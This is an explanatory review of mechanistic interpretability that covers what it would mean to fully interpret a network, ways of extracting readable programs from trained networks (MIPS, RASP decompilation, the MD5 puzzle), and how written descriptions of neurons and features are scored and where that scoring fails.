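# Criteria for declaring a neural network fully interpreted

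## What it would mean to interpret a whole network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and cut-offs. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. Engineers fix the form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down how the trained network arrives at its answers, and for large networks nobody fully knows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by studying the computations that a network's parts carry out.

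*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's most ambitious aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode, which is a program written loosely enough for people to read. That aim is far off for large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers sometimes say that they have fully interpreted a small network, but what they would have to show for that to be true is not fully settled, even for networks small enough to work through by hand.

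### A network with ten parameters

*AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. One of them has ten parameters, reads two numbers one after the other, and has to output the position of the smaller. ARC also built a version by hand in which every parameter is +1 or −1, and a reader can work through that version on paper.

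Call the two inputs a and b. The network has two neurons, P and Q, and each holds one number at a time. Those numbers are the network's activations. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Before a neuron stores a number it applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. After the network reads a, the neurons hold

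P = ReLU(a) and Q = ReLU(−a).

It then reads b and combines it with what the neurons already hold:

P′ = ReLU(b − P + Q) and Q′ = ReLU(−b + P − Q).

P − Q equals a for any value of a, so these simplify to P′ = ReLU(b − a) and Q′ = ReLU(a − b). The score for the first position is P′ − Q′, the score for the second is Q′ − P′, and the network outputs the position with the higher score. With a = 3 and b = 5, P′ is 2 and Q′ is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly outputs the first position. Two of the ten parameters multiply the inputs, four carry the old activations forward, and four produce the scores.

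This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. Here, P′ represents how far the second number exceeds the first. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. P′ and the weights leading into and out of it form a circuit for the cases where the second number is larger. One way to check this is ablation, which means replacing an activation with a fixed value and seeing what changes. Setting Q′ to zero leaves the scores for 3 and 5 unchanged, but for 5 and 3 both scores drop to zero and the network has no answer.

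Loss is the number that training reduces. ARC's networks use a common loss called cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. For 3 and 5, the hand-built network puts about 98% on the right position, so the loss is about 0.02. For 3 and 3.1, it still answers correctly but puts only 55% on the right position, so the loss is about 0.6. A network can therefore be right every time and still have a loss well above zero, so explaining why it answers correctly is not enough to explain its loss.

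The hand-built weights are exact. After a harmless rescaling, the trained weights have the same signs but somewhat different sizes. The trained network gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong when both numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the errors fall on pairs that are almost equal. So "it outputs the position of the smaller number" describes the trained network very well but is not strictly true.

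### The comparison with compiled software

Researchers usually explain the goal by comparing it to reverse engineering software. A programmer writes source code, with named variables and comments, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a string of machine instructions without names. Reverse engineers start from the binary and try to recover something a person can read. The first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, given by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, rests on this picture of turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces that definition through the later literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) works out the parallel part by part, and the last column of the table below applies it to the ten-parameter network.

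| Compiled program | Neural network | Ten-parameter example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters | The ten weights |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture, the fixed form of the calculation | Two neurons, ReLU, two reading steps |
| Contents of memory | Activations | The current values of P and Q |
| Variable | Neuron or feature | b − a |

Olah uses the comparison mainly to explain why full understanding might be possible. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can understand a large network by going through its inputs. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software, but they can read the code, which is a short description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are a finite description too, if people can learn to read them. To do that, they must first know what the activations stand for, just as y = x +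 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. This is often harder with networks than with binaries, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and so don't each correspond to one variable.

A reverse engineer's reconstruction of a compiled program can in principle be checked for completeness against the original source code. A trained network never had source code, so there is no original against which to check an interpretation of it.

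### One behaviour, all behaviour, every parameter

"We have reverse-engineered this network" can be a claim of three quite different sizes.

The smallest claim is to have explained one behaviour, and most published circuits claim only this. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) discusses a well-known 2022 circuit for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, and leaves out the model's other main type of layer. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (an attention head has many channels), though in models specially trained to have few connections. A clean circuit is still poor evidence about the rest of the network because even in these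 models, Gao writes, neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much less interpretable than those inside the circuits.

An explanation of one mechanism may not cover a behaviour from end to end. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model continue a repeating sequence such as ABABA with B by looking up what followed A before. A complete causal account would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern, and how it gets from the looked-up position to the prediction. Some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that run from input to output. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that definition would exclude most early work in the field, and few have adopted it.

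A larger claim is to explain everything the network does on a stated input distribution, meaning a set of inputs with given frequencies. The distribution is part of the claim because a description's accuracy depends on it. On bell-curve inputs, the trained ten-parameter network matches its short description in all but 1 case in 13,000. On a distribution of only near-ties, the same description would fail on a large share of inputs.

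The third claim is that every parameter has an explanation. This doesn't follow from the second claim. Suppose the hand-built network only receives positive numbers. Then Q is always zero after the first step, and the two weights that carry Q forward never affect anything. An explanation could account for all behaviour on positive inputs without mentioning those two weights, which are a fifth of the parameters, even though they matter once the network receives a negative number.

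Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have made one of the most serious attempts at this third kind of coverage in a language model. They split the weight matrices of a model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces which, together with a remainder they try to keep small, add up to the original weights. Most of the parameters are still unexplained. The researchers left out the matrices that translate between text and activations, which hold more than half of the parameters, and they traced by hand how the pieces work together for only a few behaviours, such as closing brackets. They also call their explanations incomplete because their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but don't contain enough information to compute the model's output.

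Explaining one behaviour does not make a network "fully interpreted", because its other behaviours remain unexplained. The phrase can mean that every parameter has been explained or that all behaviour on a named distribution has been explained, and people who use it seldom say which. Either can be true without the other. For example, a description of each part on its own may not explain what the parts do together. The strictest reading therefore requires both kinds of explanation.

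Bushnaq and colleagues hope that explanations of single inputs will combine into explanations of narrow groups of inputs, and eventually into a complete account of the network. They are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asked whether every small region of the data might have its own good explanation while the network as a whole has none.

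### Five demands, and a table that meets one of them

People commonly make five demands on the quality of an explanation, whatever its scope. It should express the learned method as a program that a person can read, and it should document every part of the network. It should give the same outputs as the network and reach them by the same internal steps; the degree to which its steps match is its faithfulness. Finally, it should account for the network's performance, so that someone could use it to work out the network's accuracy or loss. ARC bases its own numerical definition of full understanding on this last demand.

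A lookup table shows that these demands are separate. A table of the ten-parameter network's answers for every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 rows and agrees with the network perfectly on those inputs. But nothing in it corresponds to P, Q or b − a, and it documents none of the ten weights. A network that had memorised all 10,000 answers would produce the same table. Counting the correct rows gives the accuracy, but only because someone has already tested every case. Each row is easy to read, but the rule "choose the smaller" appears nowhere in the table, so a reader would have to discover it unaided.

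A language model has too many possible inputs for the table to exist. The one that Bushnaq and colleagues studied takes up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,277, which makes roughly 10 to the power 2,407 different inputs of full length. But a more respectable-looking explanation can fail in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for each training example, chosen so that this component alone reproduces the network's output on that example. The decomposition would match every output in the training data, and one could construct it without looking inside the network. They call it a giant lookup table, and they test their own components under many combinations of ablations largely to rule out such decompositions.

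The opposite cheat is to offer the network itself as the interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a human-understandable description whose outputs stay within a set error of a circuit's outputs on a given task. Under the formal definition, every circuit has at least one interpretation, the circuit itself, which the paper calls the trivial interpretation and describes as not very useful. Similarly, a full list of the weights matches the network's outputs and internal steps and omits no parameter. Such a list nearly explains a network with ten weights, but a reader given a list of 67 million knows as little as before. Counting parts has a similar problem, because someone could call the whole model a single component and declare the decomposition complete. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring each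 component to be simple, but they add that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a component is.

### No agreed definition

Researchers acknowledge that they have no agreed standard for full interpretation. Gao writes that there is no "watertight definition" of full understanding. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that the field "does not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description, let alone a complete one. By their account, the field relies on a set of working assumptions: that activations encode the variables of an internal computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can to some degree understand. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the field's scope and standards as evolving.

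Part of the problem is that the field's basic terms have no agreed definitions. Olah considered several definitions of "feature" and was satisfied with none. Defining a feature as a meaningful property that people can put into words excludes any feature humans don't understand. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" qualifies as much as "car" does. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations break down, but admitted that this is fuzzy. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the open problems for the next decade. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that different papers also use "mechanism" and "circuit" for different measurable quantities, which makes their results hard to compare. Two teams can therefore both report a complete set of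 circuits and mean different things by it.

It is also unclear whether a network has only one correct explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied networks on the same algorithmic task and produced two seemingly valid explanations of the same model, with contradictory mechanisms. The field had no systematic way to choose between them. A coarse description and a detailed one can both be true of the same network, but when two explanations give contradictory mechanisms, at least one must be wrong about what happens inside.

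ARC suggests that uncertainty over what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean is one likely reason researchers have put so little effort into fully understanding even slightly complex networks. The largest of its own networks that ARC more or less fully understands, by its own standard, has 32 parameters. ARC made a serious effort to understand one with 432 parameters but fell short.

Gao disagrees that the missing definition holds the field back. Artificial general intelligence is also hard to define, yet AI capabilities have advanced very quickly because researchers had measures they could improve on. Interpretability has such measures too, with plenty of room for improvement, since every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao's colleagues can think of. (Whether anyone could ever get a full score for a large model is a separate dispute.) This seems right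 as an argument about how to make progress, because people can tell that one explanation is better than another without knowing what a complete one would be. But they can't check a claim that a network is "fully interpreted" without a stated criterion.

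## Writing the learned program so that a person can read it

A network's multiplications and additions already form a program, so translating it into code is mechanical. People who ask for a readable program want more. They may want a person to be able to run the program by hand, understand every part of it, or explain why the whole works.

### Running it, understanding the parts, explaining the whole

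Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses the word "simulatability" for running a model by hand. A model has this property if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton calls understanding the parts "decomposability": every input, parameter and calculation needs an intuitive explanation. Neither term covers knowing why the whole works. (Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" concerns the training procedure, for example whether it is sure to converge on a single solution.)

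The hand-built network with ten weights has all three properties, because a reader can do its arithmetic on paper, say what P′ stands for, and see that the method is subtraction.

Length matters most for running a program by hand. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is limited enough to keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is readable in itself, and a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) adds that simple rules don't help if there are very many of them. A very large program can still take little time to run. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have about a million endpoints, but a person could classify one case in a few minutes without seeing most of the tree.

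Names matter most for understanding the program's individual parts. A reader can understand a step that checks whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, but not the same step applied to an unnamed input. But a name can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or immunodeficiency, so it would be a mistake to call that weight "the effect of vaccination".

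A program is easier to understand as a whole if it uses an algorithm the reader already knows. For example, someone who recognises column addition with carrying doesn't have to work out from the code why it works for numbers of any length.

No standard test exists for either of Lipton's properties. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. Researchers have extracted some programs from networks that a person can simulate but whose parts they can't explain, which contradicts the claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that people can explain the parts of any model they can simulate.

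### MIPS: from weights to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), an early attempt to extract programs from networks automatically. Research has since moved on to other kinds of network, but MIPS is still a good illustration of what extracting a program involves. It works on small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The ten-parameter network is one of these. MIPS has four stages.

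MIPS tries network architectures of different sizes, trains each from five random starting points, and keeps the smallest network it finds that gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples.

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, if all the numbers in the hidden state double and the weights applied to them halve, the outputs stay the same. Freshly trained weights therefore look random even when the underlying method is simple. MIPS simplifies the network by changing the coordinates of the hidden state so that its numbers interact as little as possible, and adjusting the weights to compensate. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

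**Finding discrete states.** The tasks involve only bits and whole numbers, so the hidden state should take only certain values. When Michaud and colleagues recorded 10,000 hidden states from a network that adds binary numbers, the states fell into four tight clusters, which represent the four combinations of two bits, the output digit and the carry. Hidden states that represent whole numbers form a regular grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS rewrites them as 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and then works with those whole numbers. A set of lookup tables can now describe the entire network.

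MIPS then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table. For bits, a formula always exists, because one can list every case in which the answer is 1 and join the cases with "or". For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula and then searches by brute force through expressions of up to six symbols. It puts the formulas it finds into a standard Python loop.

For binary addition, the core of the program is two lines. At each step it reads two digits, c and d, and updates two remembered bits, a and b. The new a is 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, and the new b is 1 if at least two of them are. The program outputs a, and b is the carry. This is the schoolbook method, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder. A person can run it, name its parts and say why it works. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that the program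 correctly adds any two strings of ten bits. The proof is about the program, so it applies to the network only if the program was extracted correctly.

MIPS found a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had excluded every task on which training failed to reach perfect accuracy, so all 30 of MIPS's failures involved networks that worked. In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the 62 tasks from examples, but failed on 13 of those that MIPS solved. This comparison does not apply to current models.

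The MIPS paper gives two main reasons why the method fails on some networks. In some, the hidden states are too noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong. A person looking at the table can often still see the rule, but a search for an exact formula fails. Other networks, such as those that report the most frequent digit so far, use continuous quantities instead of discrete states, and MIPS had no way to handle these.

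Network size doesn't explain the failures. MIPS failed on the network that adds numbers in base 3, although that network's hidden state is the same size as the binary adder's and its output part has only one more neuron. MIPS extracted a program for the running total modulo 3 but not for modulo 4 through 8, even though researchers had already worked out by hand how a small transformer does modular addition.

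### Programs from transformers

Language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention heads. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do, and several groups have used it or a similar language to write out the programs they extract. It is easier to constrain a transformer during training so that the result is readable. Friedman and colleagues (2023) and Lai-Dang and colleagues (2025) imposed constraints strict enough that each trained model translates directly into a program.

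In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) took the same route but aimed for shorter programs. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head learns to copy a single number from one position, and each small sub-network normally combines two numbers. After training, they check whether a head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and they fit a formula to each sub-network. The extracted Python was perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, nearly all of which MIPS had also solved. It also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't do. Its accuracy on the worst task, simulating motion in a magnetic field, was 2%.

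Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first translate an ordinary small transformer into a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if layer normalisation, a rescaling step, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. But it is useless to a reader, because the number of paths grows so quickly with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became 56 lines and a four-layer model became 16,201,616.

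The researchers then remove every line that hardly affects the model's predictions, and replace matrices with named operations where they can. Both models reduce to equivalent three-line programs, which count how often each character occurs and use the counts as scores. These simplifications make the programs less exact. Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs.

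Where the models kept working on inputs longer than those in training, Huang and colleagues succeeded by that standard on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed rule). They failed on all six tasks where the models did not generalise, and they interpret these failures as evidence that those models probably contain no short program.

That is plausible, but a failed extraction is weak evidence for it. The method worked on models that recognise correctly nested brackets to depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed at depth 3 because it could not simplify that model's layer normalisation. It seems unlikely that the task has a short program at those other depths but not at 3. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program because its training data is so varied, but it might contain such programs for individual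 tasks.

### Exact but unreadable, readable but inexact

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program was accurate, whether or not anyone could read it. One of their programs adds up the last five numbers in a list. It keeps five variables, a to e, and updates them with lines such as "new b = b − c − d − e + x + 480", where x is the incoming number. A reader can run this by hand, but few could tell what b represents without doing some algebra. Once five numbers have gone in, b is the sum of the last five, plus the second most recent number again, minus 11. The extra terms serve only to cancel out later. The paper prints the program in two places with different starting values for four of the five variables. Both versions give the same outputs because the difference disappears after one step, but a reader could easily miss this.

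This program is simulatable but not decomposable. When MIPS applied its full set of simplifications, it produced an equally accurate program that stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them up. So exactness and readability don't always conflict, and a program that looks unreadable may only be written in the wrong coordinates.

Simplifying a program sometimes leaves out part of what the network does. For the task of checking whether two bits are both 1, MIPS wrote a formula with six clauses and two remembered bits. The shorter formula "c and d" gives the same answer in every case, but it drops the remembered bits, which record something about earlier inputs and never affect the output. An explanation of what the network does at each step has to include those bits, even though they aren't needed to predict outputs.

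Zhang and colleagues give both a raw and a tidied program for parity, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. With its full coefficients, the raw program is off by about a millionth. With coefficients rounded to two decimal places, as printed in the paper, it outputs 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014 for the four possible pairs. The tidied formula, x + y − 2xy, gives exactly 0, 1, 1 and 0. It is easier to recognise, but it is more accurate than the network, so it doesn't describe the network exactly. It also doesn't show that two attention heads fetch the same bit.

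Tidying a learned program can change the method it describes. In a task about a weight on a spring, the network normally computes each position from the previous two positions and the current input. When Zhang and colleagues blocked access to those two positions, it learned to use the position three steps back and the last two inputs. Applying the first rule twice gives the second, so software that simplifies algebra could convert one into the other and report a rule the network doesn't use. Anyone who publishes a tidied program should therefore also publish the raw one and state how often each agrees with the network.

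### A network that computes MD5

A program far too long to read can be described briefly once somebody recognises it. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how this happened with a puzzle the trading firm released publicly. The firm provided a network of about 2,500 linear layers, with all its weights, that outputs 0 for almost any text. The puzzle makers had designed the weights by hand, and a student named Alex, who solved the puzzle, saw this at once because every weight was a whole number. The networks in Stephen Casper's 2023 interpretability challenges, by contrast, had learned their weights in training.

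Alex began at the end of the network. The last two layers take 16 whole numbers and compare each number v with a stored value t by computing

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1).

This is 1 if v equals t and 0 otherwise. For instance, if v is one too large, the terms are 0, −2 and 2, which sum to 0. The final layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match. The remaining question was how the network computes those 16 numbers from the text.

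Alex spent days making the rest smaller. Most nodes in many layers just passed a number on, and merging these and other redundant nodes cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Alex then worked out what range of values each node could take and rewrote the network as a logic problem with 200,000 true-or-false variables. After a day, a solver had cut the number of variables to 20,000 and could get no further, and the result was still unreadable.

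Then Alex asked what a puzzle maker would put in a network that no solver could crack. A pattern of 48 layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles text into a short code and is very hard to reverse. Alex put some text into the network, compared the numbers near the end with the outputs of several common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched. Alex could then describe the network in one sentence: it computes the MD5 hash of the text and outputs 1 if the hash equals a stored value.

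That sentence is short because MD5 has a public specification, which the reader has to know or look up. Recognising MD5 explains why the solver got stuck, though it doesn't make the network any easier to run by hand. It also helped Alex understand the network's parts by matching groups of neurons to variables in the MD5 algorithm.

The sentence is also slightly false, because the network stores the length incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters and no longer computes MD5. The puzzle makers hadn't intended this and learned of it from Alex, who traced the bug to the first seven layers and found that a modified version of MD5 could reproduce it. An exact description, "MD5, with this error for long texts", is still readable. But people had built a known algorithm into this network, whereas a trained network may use a method that nobody has named.

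### When the right program is a table

When a function follows no rule, the right program for it is a table. A network that gives the capital of each country must store the answers in some form, because "Paris" can't be worked out from the word "France". A formula that reproduced the same answers would be no shorter than the table and would wrongly suggest a pattern. The ten-parameter network, however, subtracts, so a table is the wrong program for it even where the table's answers are right. To tell which case applies, one has to look at how the network produces its outputs or compare the lengths of the table and the rule, which surprise accounting measures in bits.

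Some of the programs Huang and colleagues extracted consist partly of tables. Given "12 16", one of their models outputs 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. Its program contains a matrix that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, with a separate entry for each number. A person would write "add one", which is shorter but, unlike the table, implies that the model could continue past the largest number in its vocabulary.

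### When an AI system writes or reads the code

Lipton defines simulatability for a human reader with limited time and memory. Without those limits the term means very little, because any computer can run a network from its weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict the outputs of small transformers from their weights, with 99.0% accuracy on transformers it had not seen in training. The language model needs five passes for each run of the small transformer, and ordinary code computes the non-linear steps between passes. Its predictions don't give a person an explanation of how the small transformer works.

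An AI system can also write the explanation as code that people can check. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. They then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each to translate the weights into Python independently, without running the network. Both took a few minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also agreed on how the network works: two units track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, the next layer moves the paddle there, and no part of the network responds to the bricks.

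This is about as good as a readable explanation gets, but the network was an easy case. Astra had designed a strategy and translated it into weights, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Reading the strategy back from them is closer to solving the Jane Street puzzle than to interpreting a trained network, where nearly every weight matters. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. Nobody has a simple program for recognizing handwritten digits, and the networks Astra wrote for that task were right only about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

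AI readers can also supply names that the weights don't support. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text. Claude's arithmetic was often right, and on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal pictures, it correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the groups but got every class it named wrong, apparently because it relied on the usual order. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos, and used the name "frog" for an output whose supporting feature responds most strongly to trees.

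A program that an AI system has extracted needs two checks. The first is to run it beside the network and compare their outputs, which works equally well whoever wrote the code. The second is for people to check the variable names and comments against the network's weights and activations, because the names and comments make the code readable and comparing outputs doesn't test them.

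## Documenting every part of the network

A readable program can leave out things the network does, such as the two remembered bits that MIPS's shortened formula dropped. Documentation instead requires an entry for each part of the network, so a part that nobody understands shows up as a blank entry.

### What an entry should contain

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a format for explanations with three fields: the part of the model, a hypothesis about what it does, and evidence for that hypothesis. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment such as ablation. A reader can understand the hypothesis without following the evidence, much as a patient can understand what a beta-blocker does without reading the clinical trials. A list of how strongly each input influenced an output can only be evidence in this format, not an explanation,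 because it includes no hypothesis about what any part does.

The hypothesis for a neuron has to cover both what the neuron responds to and what it affects. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives this example to show a limit of its own descriptions, which cover only what a neuron responds to. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests a feature's description separately for each. To test what the feature responds to, the researchers generate texts that fit the description and check that they activate the feature more than neutral texts do. To test what it affects, they hold the feature at a high value while the model writes, then check whether a language model given the description can pick out the resulting text.

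The entry should also say which inputs the researchers used, how often the description fails, and how to repeat the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, offer a minimum checklist: the body of text, the way examples were chosen, the number of independent samples, the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of how stable the results are. An entry for an invented neuron in a small language model might look like this:

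| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Layer 3, neuron 212 |
| Responds to | Names of months |
| Affects | Makes a number more likely as the next token. Fixing the neuron at its average activation lowers that probability after a month name from 41% to 33% |
| Tested on | 1,000,000 tokens of English news, none of them used in writing the description. No tests on code or other languages |
| Failures | Inactive on 200 of 2,000 month names, mostly "May" and "March". Active on 600 other tokens: 450 names of weekdays and 150 with no known pattern |
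| Stability | In five fresh samples of the same size, the neuron missed between 9% and 12% of month names |
| To repeat | Model weights, activation threshold, list of passages, random seeds, ablation code, name and version of the model that wrote the description |

Measuring a description's errors takes two numbers, because a neuron can be inactive on tokens that fit the description and active on tokens that don't. This neuron is active on 90% of month names, but month names make up only 75% of the tokens on which it is active. The entry also doesn't explain how earlier layers detect a month, so it gives little reason to expect the same behaviour on unusual text.

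### Scoring written descriptions

People can't write such entries by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, and its method of scoring the results became the model for later work. GPT-4 first reads passages that show the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description. It then receives the description with other passages, this time without the activations, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

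r = Σ(a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(p − mean of p)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Suppose the invented neuron's activations on the five tokens of "Not in June but Friday" are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 3. A model given only the description "names of months" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, even though the description doesn't cover "Friday".

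OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons scored that high, but the vast majority scored poorly. Later studies refined the procedure. *NeuronScope* (2026) computes the score on held-out data, so that a description can't score well just by fitting the examples used to write it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models to write the description and to make the predictions, because two copies of one model may make the same error and still produce a high score.

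Much of this work now describes the features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations into a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. Predicting every activation is expensive, so researchers often use cheaper tests. In "detection", a language model uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one system that uses detection and freely available models cut the cost about 150-fold.

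### Errors behind a high score

OpenAI's scores came from ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows why a test on so few passages can fail to detect a bad description. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

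Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tested 300 of the neurons with a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8, using sentences written to fit each description as well as sentences that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fit the description. Among these neurons, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate. The researchers also copied activations from one input to another and found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts through to the model's output.

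The choice of statistic matters as well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that is active on pictures of cats and dogs but not of other animals. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" if we test only on pictures that activate the neuron, and so does "dog" if we test only on pictures that fit the description. The paper tests 18 evaluation methods on descriptions deliberately made too narrow or too broad, and only five reliably gave the worse description a lower score. Correlation was one of the five, but it failed when computed on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, as OpenAI had done.

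Some tests can be passed without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts descriptions of features. Passages that didn't activate a feature had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counts the marks, and is given the number in the inactive passages, reached 97% accuracy (averaged over the two kinds of passage), compared with 84% for the language models that read the descriptions. The descriptions still help predict activations. When Chen cut passages at random places to remove clues about position, predictions from the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the activations, compared with 0.01 for shuffled descriptions. Chen recommends publishing every score beside the best score that a rule can get without the description.

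Even an honestly run test can give a different result when repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues drew fresh examples from the same text and found that a feature's correlation score on one draw barely predicted its score on the next. The average over all features stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages hides the problem. Rewording a description changed its correlation score much less than drawing new examples did.

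A description can also be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, so the descriptions may well have been correct. High scores therefore can't show that a record has captured the computations that make a trained model useful.

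### Describing individual weights

Most descriptions cover neurons or features. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, and when each one matters across the whole training distribution rather than in one narrow task. The ICML 2026 conference lists the study under a bolder title, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

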